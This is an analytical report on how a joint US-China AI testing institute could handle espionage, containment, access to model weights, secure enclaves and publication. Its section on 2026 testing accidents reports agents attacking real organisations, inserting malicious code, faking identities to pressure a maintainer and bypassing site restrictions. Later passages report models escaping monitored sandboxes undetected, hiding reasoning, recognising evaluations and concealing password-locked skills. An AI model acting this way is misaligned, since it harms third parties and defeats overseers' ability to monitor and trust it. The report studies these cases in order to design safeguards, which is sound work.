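IIASA did no confidential research, partly so that intelligence agencies would have little reason to place people there. According to McDonald, Raiffa kept no confidential files as director and never locked his office. Over the years, staff suspected several colleagues from both East and West of working for intelligence agencies. Raiffa tolerated them, to the dismay of American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen.

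Raiffa worried more about defections. Several Eastern scientists approached him about defecting, but he didn't help them because a defection would probably have ended the institute. Czechoslovakia was already reluctant to send good researchers in case they didn't come back. An AI institute would face the same problem if a Chinese tester wanted to stay in Singapore permanently, and it should tell all its staff in writing that it won't help anyone change countries.

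Having no secrets didn't protect IIASA from accusations. In 1981 the British newsweekly *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official who served as IIASA's Secretary and handled its external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, but after talking to Levien he resigned immediately and went home, saying that even the allegation could damage IIASA. The Reagan administration was already trying to cut IIASA's funding, and it soon cited national security as another reason.

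People still disagree about how much spying went on. McDonald reports that some people think the classified record of Soviet misuse fully justifies the American decision to stop paying, while others call that record an embarrassment to US intelligence. IIASA rearranged its international computer connections during the 1980s, and in 1989 two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected the institute. Late that year, US agencies concluded that they no longer had a security reason to stay out. McDonald doesn't know which of IIASA's precautions made a difference, and the fall of the Berlin Wall shortly before probably mattered more.

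The charge against Belozerov concerned oil exploration, not IIASA's research. An institute can give an intelligence officer cover to live in a city useful for spying, even if the institute itself holds no secrets. The host country should therefore remain free to expel an AI institute's staff, whatever immunity it gives them.

### What an AI institute would have to hide

An AI institute could copy IIASA's rule only if it limited its work to methods and to models that anyone can download. Once it tested an unreleased model, it would have something worth stealing. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, and even testers without access to the weights would learn what a rival's next product can do.

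The institute would have to keep its test questions secret, even the harmless ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. The hardest secrets to handle would be the weaknesses testers found, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

These secrets don't last forever, so the institute could hold as few as possible. It should delete its copy of a model when the test ends and replace test questions after a few uses. It should also report each weakness to the developer on the day it finds it. Once the developer has fixed the problem, the institute should delete the details, because a permanent library of ways to break American and Chinese models would be an obvious target for intelligence services.

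### Who should vet the staff?

The easiest arrangement is for each government to clear its own nationals, since it already has their records. But a Chinese background check would mainly establish that a tester was loyal to China, and either Beijing or Washington could clear its own intelligence officers. Such vetting mostly catches people whom their own government considers a risk, such as a tester with heavy debts who might sell a model to criminals.

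Requiring both governments to clear everyone would make it harder to plant a spy, but it would also let each government keep out the other's best testers. Limiting formal objections would do little to prevent this, because a government could still block someone by claiming that it hadn't finished its checks. Background-check files would also help an intelligence service recruit or blackmail people, because they cover debts, illnesses, affairs and relatives abroad. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. After that theft, Washington is unlikely to agree to share such records.

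The institute could vet its own staff, so that neither government would see their files or be able to veto a hire. However, it would have no police records or intelligence reports to check. A hostile state could get an intelligence officer hired with a real degree, a few real publications and a former supervisor willing to lie. It could also try to recruit the institute's head of security, who would know every employee's weaknesses.

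On balance, each government should clear its own nationals, and the other should have only the limited right to object described earlier. The institute should check what it can, such as identity, past jobs and payments from AI companies.

A competent intelligence officer could still get past these safeguards. Even an honest tester might have to share what they learned, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. American agencies sometimes ask returning travellers what they saw, though travellers can refuse. The institute should assume, as Raiffa did, that some of its staff report to their governments.

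### Limiting what a spy could take

Organisations that handle secrets usually divide them into compartments, so that people see only what they need for their work. If an institute ran twelve tests a year and let every scientist read every file, one spy could learn about all twelve models. Restricting each scientist to the files of two assigned tests would reduce that number to two.

But each test team would include both Americans and Chinese, so both governments would have people inside every compartment. Compartments would protect a developer from thieves, careless staff and third countries, but they would do little to protect an American developer from the Chinese government.

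Dividing the work within each team would help more. In the planted-flaw test, the people who write the programs don't need to see the model, and those who run the model don't need to know where the flaws are. A computer can compare the answers.

A two-person rule, like those nuclear forces use to prevent one person from launching a weapon, would protect the model weights. One American and one Chinese tester would each hold half of the credentials needed to start a model, change the test or copy a file. The two would have to come from different sides because testers working for the same government could act together.

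A limit on outgoing data would back this up. The 2-trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief could send out a complete copy in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need 185 days if the hardware limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second.

Neither measure stops people from remembering what they see. A tester couldn't memorise 2,000 gigabytes, but could easily memorise a sentence that defeats a model's safeguards. The institute can only reduce the damage by telling the developer quickly, though some weaknesses will take weeks to fix.

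The visitors' own software could also contain a hidden way to copy data. Bucknall and colleagues explain that under the Open Skies Treaty, the observed country can inspect the aircraft before a flight to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors, or it can supply its own aircraft. Similarly, a developer's government could inspect the test software in advance or provide the computers. If it provided the computers, the visitors would need proof that those computers were running the right model.

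Both sides should also be able to check the logs, which would record every prompt, answer and change of settings. The full log would stay inside the building, because sending copies to both governments would spread the secrets the institute was trying to protect. The governments could instead receive a hash of each entry, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different hash. The computer would include the previous entry's hash in each calculation and send the new hashes to both governments every hour. If somebody later deleted a failed attempt, the remaining entries would no longer match those hashes. Inspectors from either side could compare the two inside the building.

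The institute should prefer testers without security clearances. An American who holds one knows secrets unrelated to the test, so they are a more attractive target for spies. Someone who has never held a clearance can give away only the institute's own secrets. The drawback is that national security agencies couldn't tell these testers which AI abilities worried them most, and would have to do any classified follow-up at home.

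### The Cox Report

Good rules may not save an institute if a spy scandal breaks out elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began technical exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes, including the one that designs China's warheads. The exchanges covered unclassified subjects such as guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying a test ban. In 1998, at an institute near Beijing, the two sides jointly demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material.

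In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified report on Chinese espionage. The Cox Report said that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. It described a long collection effort that combined spying with the study of open publications and extensive contact with scientists from the weapons laboratories.

The exchanges stopped. They were already under strain because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before the Cox Report came out, and China had suspended arms control talks in response. The report's charges then made contact between weapons laboratories very hard to defend in Washington. When the two countries resumed work on nuclear security several years later, they concentrated on civilian material.

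Chinese officials denied the thefts the report alleged and showed journalists warhead details that were available on public websites. In December 1999, scholars at Stanford University published an assessment that found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the report. Its editor, Michael May, knew the subject well but wasn't neutral, since he had once directed Livermore.

In their own damage assessment that April, the US intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They couldn't tell how much China owed to spying and how much to publications, conversations and its own research. They also saw no sign that China had used the information to modernise the weapons it had already deployed.

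The critics were right that the report overstated its case, but there had been real spying. Whether the exchanges caused the losses matters more for a joint institute, and nobody showed publicly that they did. The most notorious alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, predated the exchange programme.

The affair also hurt Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos whom investigators suspected of passing on the W-88 information. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. The judge apologised to him. Chinese-American testers, whom a joint institute would badly want, might reasonably worry about similar treatment.

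An AI institute should share no offices or staff with weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies. It should also decide in advance how to handle a government's accusation that a tester is spying. The director could suspend the tester on full pay while a panel of one American, one Chinese and one person from a third country examined the evidence. Everyone else could keep working. Because governments often refuse to reveal intelligence, a government that showed the panel nothing could still have the tester removed, but this should use up one of the limited number of objections it is allowed.

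### The testing accidents of 2026

An institute's own tests can also cause harm. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what happened in July 2026 when the institute tested seven models on simulated computer networks. The models acted as agents, working on their own over many steps. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

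In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

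This activity began on July 25, but AISI didn't notice until July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it had no system designed to watch the test as it happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

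Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber tests that a single outside partner had built. The tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured connection gave the models access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth accident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

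In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

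Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's staff must now justify any decision to allow it, and the institute is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. The company now asks outside cyber testers to keep the internet off by default. Before a test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision and check that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model not to use the internet. If they instead tell it that it has no access, and that is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of the simulation.

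### When an accident looks like an attack

AISI is an agency of a friendly government, so American companies had little reason to suspect it of attacking them. A joint institute couldn't count on that trust. Suppose Chinese testers in Singapore are leading a test of an American model, and the model breaks into a Shanghai hospital's computers. Beijing may see an American AI attacking a Chinese hospital, while Washington may suspect that the Chinese testers arranged it. Conversely, a government might use the institute to carry out a real attack and then call it an accident.

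AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. A joint institute should go further and ban internet access in all its cyber tests. It could give the models a stored copy of the tools they would normally download. Some models would probably score lower without a live connection, but the institute's main purpose is to produce results that both sides accept, and a closed network is good enough for that.

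The institute would also need more than one barrier to contain the models it tests. If it ran 20,000 tests a year and the model tried to get out in 1% of them, there would be 200 attempts. A barrier that failed once in 100 attempts would let through an average of two a year. A second barrier with the same failure rate would cut this to one every 50 years, if the two failed independently.

That is a big assumption, because one mistake or unknown flaw can defeat two similar barriers at once. The institute could make this less likely by putting a Chinese-built sandbox, or sealed test environment, inside an American-built one, so that a backdoor in one would not open the other. Each side would have to let the other inspect its software, but there is some precedent for sharing safety devices. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised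 use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

Any tester should be able to stop a run immediately. The director should then decide within a day whether to restart it, to keep governments from using this power to block tests they dislike.

If a model escaped, the institute should tell both governments at the same time, within an hour, even if it knew very little. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September would be the natural route. The institute should also give both governments a list of its internet addresses in advance, so that anyone who traced an intrusion to one of those addresses would know whom to call.

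The institute should search its transcripts within days of each test, because a rival that discovered a seven-month-old break-in on its own would probably not believe that nobody at the institute had known. It should also appoint outside investigators before any accident happens. AISI and Anthropic both turned to METR, an American evaluation group, after their accidents, but Beijing would probably want Chinese investigators involved too. The investigators should be able to read the full logs and question the testers without either government's permission.

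## How can it test a model whose owner will not hand it over?

The institute could avoid the worst dangers of holding a model's weights by testing the model without them. This matters mainly for American models and the growing number of Chinese models that aren't open source, because their owners won't send the weights to a building where a rival government's staff work. So the testers have to find out how much they can learn without the weights.

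### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the website, app or paid connection that any customer uses. Testers need nobody's permission to use it, and they see the same product as the public, but it is a poor way to measure ability. Suppose a model can find the planted flaw in 62 of 100 programs, but refuses to look at 30 of them because its safeguards misclassify the request as hacking. It finds the flaw in 41 of the other 70. The testers know only that its real score is between 41% and 71%. The company also sees every question and could train its next model on them. If it recognised the testers' accounts, it could give them a different model.

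At the next level, the developer turns off the model's safeguards, as Anthropic did for AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5. Testers still have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. The model now tries all 100 programs and gets 62 right. By comparing the two runs, the testers learn that the safeguards blocked 21 correct answers. They don't learn whether the model held back when it could have done better.

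Testers can learn more if the developer also lets them read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. The text can show whether the model analysed a program or remembered the flaw from its training, and sometimes whether it suspected it was being tested, though only if the model writes this down.

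The highest level is white-box access, which lets testers see the model's weights and internal computations. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of tests that need it. Testers can look for internal activity associated with a particular idea, such as deception, then strengthen or weaken that activity to see how the answers change. They can also check the exact probability the model gave to each word, and repeat a test offline under identical conditions.

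They can also retrain a model briefly to check for hidden skills. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. A little training on good examples often brought the skill back without the password.

White-box access still can't prove that a model is safe. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), methods for understanding a model's internals don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Outsiders also rarely get this access. Trask and colleagues say that the weights of a developer's best models go mostly to evaluators who have deep relationships with the developer, such as its own employees. But testers don't need a copy of the weights, since the developer could run their tools on its own machines.

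### Why a model's answers can mislead

Testers now learn less from reading a model's answers and reasoning than they used to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

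*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes how AISI measured the difficulty of the maths problems a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan something that never appears in its written reasoning.

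Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a joint institute that received only a log of a model's actions would miss some important behavior.

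A bigger problem is that models can recognise a test. In AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such a test may show only how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested.

The model doesn't always write this suspicion down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for it with white-box tools. An investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts linked awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier models in 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness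 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Testers with white-box access can therefore find that a result is unreliable and still not know how to correct it.

If an American model attacks a hospital in a simulation, its developer may excuse the attack by saying that the model knew the hospital wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason to doubt this defence. They replayed AISI's July accident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

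A joint institute should agree before its first test that bad behaviour counts whether or not the model recognised the test, and that good behaviour counts for less if the model probably did. Otherwise the two governments will argue about whether a model recognised the test every time one behaves badly.

### Measuring a secret object

Nuclear inspectors have had to measure weapons that the owner wouldn't let them see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the missile's canister, without opening it.

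Plutonium from dismantled warheads was a harder case. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons. Detailed readings from an ordinary radiation detector could have revealed how a country builds its bombs. Many IAEA inspectors also came from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help such countries get them.

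The solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. Detectors and a computer sat inside a shielded case. The computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the mixture of isotopes was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors saw only lights, green for yes and red for no.

American scientists demonstrated a prototype to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. The technical work succeeded, but the governments lost interest in using it. The initiative ended in 2002 with a draft agreement that neither country brought into force, so the IAEA never inspected any plutonium under it. Russian scientists still demonstrated their own version of the device in 2009.

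The owner had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, since inspectors who built it alone could hide a memory chip inside and read it at home. The inspectors had to be sure that its readings were genuine, since an owner who built it alone could wire the light to stay green.

Joint design solves part of this problem, because engineers from both sides agree on every component and keep the electronics simple enough for both to understand. But whoever builds or stores the device could still alter it. The inspectors can't check for changes by taking it apart after the measurement, because it may still contain secret readings. One solution is to build several identical copies, choose one at random for the measurement, and let the inspectors take apart some of the others, which have never been near anything secret.

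Suppose there are ten copies. The inspectors pick one at random for use and take apart five of the other nine. If the owner has tampered with one copy, the cheat succeeds only if the inspectors pick that copy for use, a one-in-ten chance. If the owner has tampered with five, the inspectors have a one-in-two chance of picking a bad copy for use. If they do, the other nine include four bad copies and five good ones, and only one of the 126 ways to choose five from nine avoids all the bad copies. The chance that the cheat succeeds is therefore 1/2 × 1/126, or about 0.4%.

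| Copies the owner tampers with | Chance that the cheat succeeds undetected | Chance that inspectors find a bad copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The owner's best plan is to tamper with a single copy. Taking more copies apart makes him more likely to be caught but doesn't lower his 10% chance of success. To lower that chance, the two sides have to build more copies. With 100, it falls to 1%. Repeating the process also helps, because an owner who tampers with one copy in each of ten inspections has only about one chance in a thousand of never getting caught.

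### Running a test inside an enclave

The nearest thing to an information barrier for AI is a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents while running a program, even from the machine's operator, and can prove which program ran. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. To prove which program ran, the chip uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software would change the hash. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

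Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for using an enclave when both the model and the questions are secret. If Chinese testers were examining an American model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the testers agree on the test program, including how it marks answers and what it releases. Each side reads the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but those parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
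2. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and compares it with the one it expects. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a current one.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the testers send in their questions, over separate encrypted connections.
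5. Both sides approve the run. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only the scores.
6. The enclave shuts down, and its memory key disappears.

Keeping the questions secret protects the testers and also helps keep the results valid. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could also cheat deliberately, by training a model to hide its abilities or behave safely only on those tasks.

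The first trials were small. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran one with AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the run took under two hours. Trask and colleagues report that it used only five rows of the question set. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the enclave hid the weights but not the model's architecture, or internal layout.

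*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a more serious trial, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. The questions came from a reserve that had never been shown to any model, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the test. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. A company and a government testing body can therefore already put secret weights and secret questions on the same machine.

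The trial still fell short of what a joint institute would need. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and marked them by hand, so more than a score left the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia engineers rather than measuring it. They also published no scores, so nobody can check whether the model did as well inside the enclave as outside it.

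The model fit on one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 2-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to run tests across many machines.

Marking the answers would also be a problem, because a program has to do it if only scores may leave the enclave. This is easy for planted flaws, whose locations are known, but refusals are harder to judge. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the marking program catches all of these but also mistakes 3% of refusals for compliance. It will report 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, and nobody outside the enclave will be able to read the answers to find out why. The two sides should test the marking program on thousands of public examples before they use it on secret ones.

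Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power. Both would take even longer if American export lawyers had to approve code from Chinese testers. The institute should get one standard test program approved and reuse it, changing only the questions.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It is a mathematical proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret numbers in it. The developer would first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the weights, then run the model and prove that the answer came from those weights. The testers could check the proof on their own computers.

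Producing these proofs is still far too slow for large models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured how long it took for three sizes of GPT-2 with a text of only 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words. The smallest model took 104 seconds, the medium one 222, and the large one, which has about 774 million parameters, 526. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 16 days on the same computer for the same text. Better hardware and methods would reduce this a lot, but a full evaluation can involve millions of words.

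The proofs also don't hide the test questions from the model's owner. Two earlier proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs assumed that the owner could see the whole audit, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An institute that used either method would have to replace its questions after every test.

The commitment is more useful than the proof, at least for now. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for proving how a developer trained a model. The developer commits to the weights once, when it releases the model, and can reuse that commitment in later audits. A joint institute could ask for a commitment when it tests a model and compare it with later ones.

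### Who made the chip?

An enclave protects its users only if they trust whoever made the chip. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, admits that its method depends on trusted hardware providers. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. That may satisfy a business, but it would reassure Beijing less because both companies would be American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing.

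The Gemini trial was even weaker in this respect. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the enclave's proof of what it was running. Some of the code was secret, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting it. These were reasonable compromises for a first trial between organisations on good terms, but a Chinese tester shouldn't accept them.

Testers could choose one server at random from ten and have experts take apart five of the others, which would make it risky for a developer to tamper with particular machines. But this works only if the experts can recognise a tampered server when they open it. The Nvidia chip in the trial has 80 billion transistors, and a flaw in its design would be in all ten servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open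 research problem.

Someone with physical access to the machine can also attack it. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted keys that could let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as an Intel enclave. Intel made one of the two enclave systems in the Gemini trial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against a determined state.

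Researchers are looking for ways around this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how to record everything that goes into and out of a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Until such methods are ready, the best arrangement is probably to test each model on chips its owner trusts, in a room that both sides guard. An American model would run on American chips, so the Chinese testers should bring only questions they are willing to let the Americans see. They should also run a few models whose scores they already know, to check that the machine isn't changing the results, although a sophisticated enough backdoor could detect those models and leave their scores unchanged.

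### Was it the same model?

The testers also need to know that the company sells the same model they tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in an enclave during both the evaluation and public use, and checking that the code and weights are the same. This would be the strongest check, but the company would have to run its whole service in enclaves that the testers could query.

Changing a single weight changes the hash, and companies update their models often. The same weights can also behave differently with new instructions, better tools or weaker safeguards. The institute should therefore record the whole set-up and agree with the developer on which changes require a new test. Without that agreement, a small update could make a result outdated within a week.

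A cheaper check is to save some questions and answers from the official test, ask the same questions through the public interface and compare the answers. The testers should use ordinary accounts so the company can't single them out. If the company secretly gave a different model to 5% of its customers, 60 queries from different accounts would have about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Spotting it would be harder, because the same model can answer the same question differently, and the testers would have to look for a pattern.

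None of these checks would reveal a stronger, undeclared model. Baker and colleagues treat finding such a model as a separate task, which involves accounting for everything known data centres do and looking for hidden ones.

### How much does a score give away?

A score releases very little data. A test with 100 questions has 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so each result carries less than seven bits of information. Even 1,000 such tests would release less than one kilobyte, which is far too little to rebuild the large model in the earlier examples, whose weights fill 2,000 gigabytes.

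But a single score can still be an important secret. A government that learns that a rival's unreleased model breaks into 80% of simulated networks can roughly judge the threat. The institute could release less, as the nuclear information barrier did, and report only whether the model's score was above an agreed limit. That would protect the developer better, but a model just under the limit would look the same as one far below it. A pass-or-fail result is enough to check a limit that both governments have accepted, but while they are deciding where to set it, they need the actual scores, at least in private.

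Developers could also learn from scores by taking the test repeatedly. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading laboratory had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site, then published only the best result. Suppose 27 versions would each find 62% of planted flaws on average, and each is tested on 100 new programs. By luck alone, the best would score about 72% and the worst about 52%. A developer that wanted its model to seem harmless would publish the worst. The institute should therefore count every run, limit the number of versions a developer may submit and decide beforehand which one is official.

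### What the verification surveys recommend

Scher and Thiergart surveyed a much wider range of ways to check what another country is doing with AI. They concluded that many of the ideal technical methods weren't ready, but that closer access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often take their place. They also noted that securely testing the right model is of limited use if the test is poor, and that the science of evaluation was still young.

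Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use outside devices that tap the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government that could choose loyal staff and coach them. In both surveys, then, access and people will have to make up for immature technology for some time.

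*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers similar topics but leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before the technical limits do. The June export order is an example, since using an enclave wouldn't have exempted a Chinese tester from it.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, take up the relationship between the two countries directly. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international meetings on AI safety, published their paper on November 24. Its authors include both Chinese and Western researchers, whereas the earlier two surveys came from American and British organisations. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it calls complementary. The methods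 discussed above fit under those headings roughly as follows:

| Approach | Examples | Readiness | Main weakness for a joint institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Testers in the room, interviews, whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on skilled and honest people |
| Proof-based | Enclaves, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs | Enclaves work in small trials; proofs are too slow for large models | Enclaves need a chip that both sides trust |
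| Infrastructure-based | Data-centre inspections, network taps, power sensors | Inspections need only permission; the devices need more research | Much more intrusive than testing one model |

The approaches work better together. A Chinese tester can watch an engineer load a model but can't tell whether it is the right one. A commitment to the weights can confirm that, but can't show whether the company is also running a stronger model. Inspectors with access to the data centre might find out, though they would also learn a lot more about the company.

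Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Two groups of researchers were able to agree on a common list of options, which is encouraging, but officials would still have to agree to use them.

### What to ask for first

If developers and governments can't agree on access, the institute will be tempted to test only models that anyone can download. That would exclude many of the most capable models, including those that led to the current talks. Nuclear negotiators made a similar choice when they left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban treaty. War on the Rocks calls these explosions "the very category that required intrusive verification".

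The institute should ask for a level of access that developers already give to some outsiders. Testers would visit the developer and use the model on its machines, with the safeguards off and the full reasoning visible. They would bring their own questions and retire them afterwards, since the developer would probably be able to see them. While the testers watched, the developer's staff would run a few agreed tools that inspect the model's internals, mainly to look for signs that it recognised the test. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would record which model the testers had used.

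The institute shouldn't rely on enclaves for its most sensitive work yet, but it could start trying them in the paired experiment. If the Chinese model in that experiment were one that anyone can download, neither country would lose a secret if the enclave failed. Both teams could run the same test on the model twice, once in the open and once in an enclave. They would find out whether the enclave changes the score and what it really costs, which the Gemini trial didn't establish.

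## Who decides what is published?

The testers in the Gemini trial didn't publish their scores, which did little harm because the trial was about the enclave, not the model. But an institute that tests models for two governments has to report what it finds. If a member could hold back results it disliked, only flattering ones would be published, and nobody would have much reason to believe them.

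Earlier joint bodies have let scientists publish under their own names, sent raw data to every member, or required both sides to approve the whole report. The United States has published its own tests of Chinese models without asking anyone's permission.

### A disclaimer instead of approval

When IIASA was new, its Eastern members and Japan wanted the national organisations to approve papers before publication. McDonald thinks this would probably have been slow. The members instead settled on a disclaimer describing each publication as the independent view of its authors.

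The disclaimer let governments tolerate papers they disliked, because publication didn't imply their endorsement. Eastern scientists also became able to raise awkward subjects at IIASA. At one of its conferences in 1983, Soviet scholars began to publicly discuss the theories of the economist Nikolai Kondratieff, which Stalin had condemned. Officials with the power to approve papers might have stopped them from writing about those theories.

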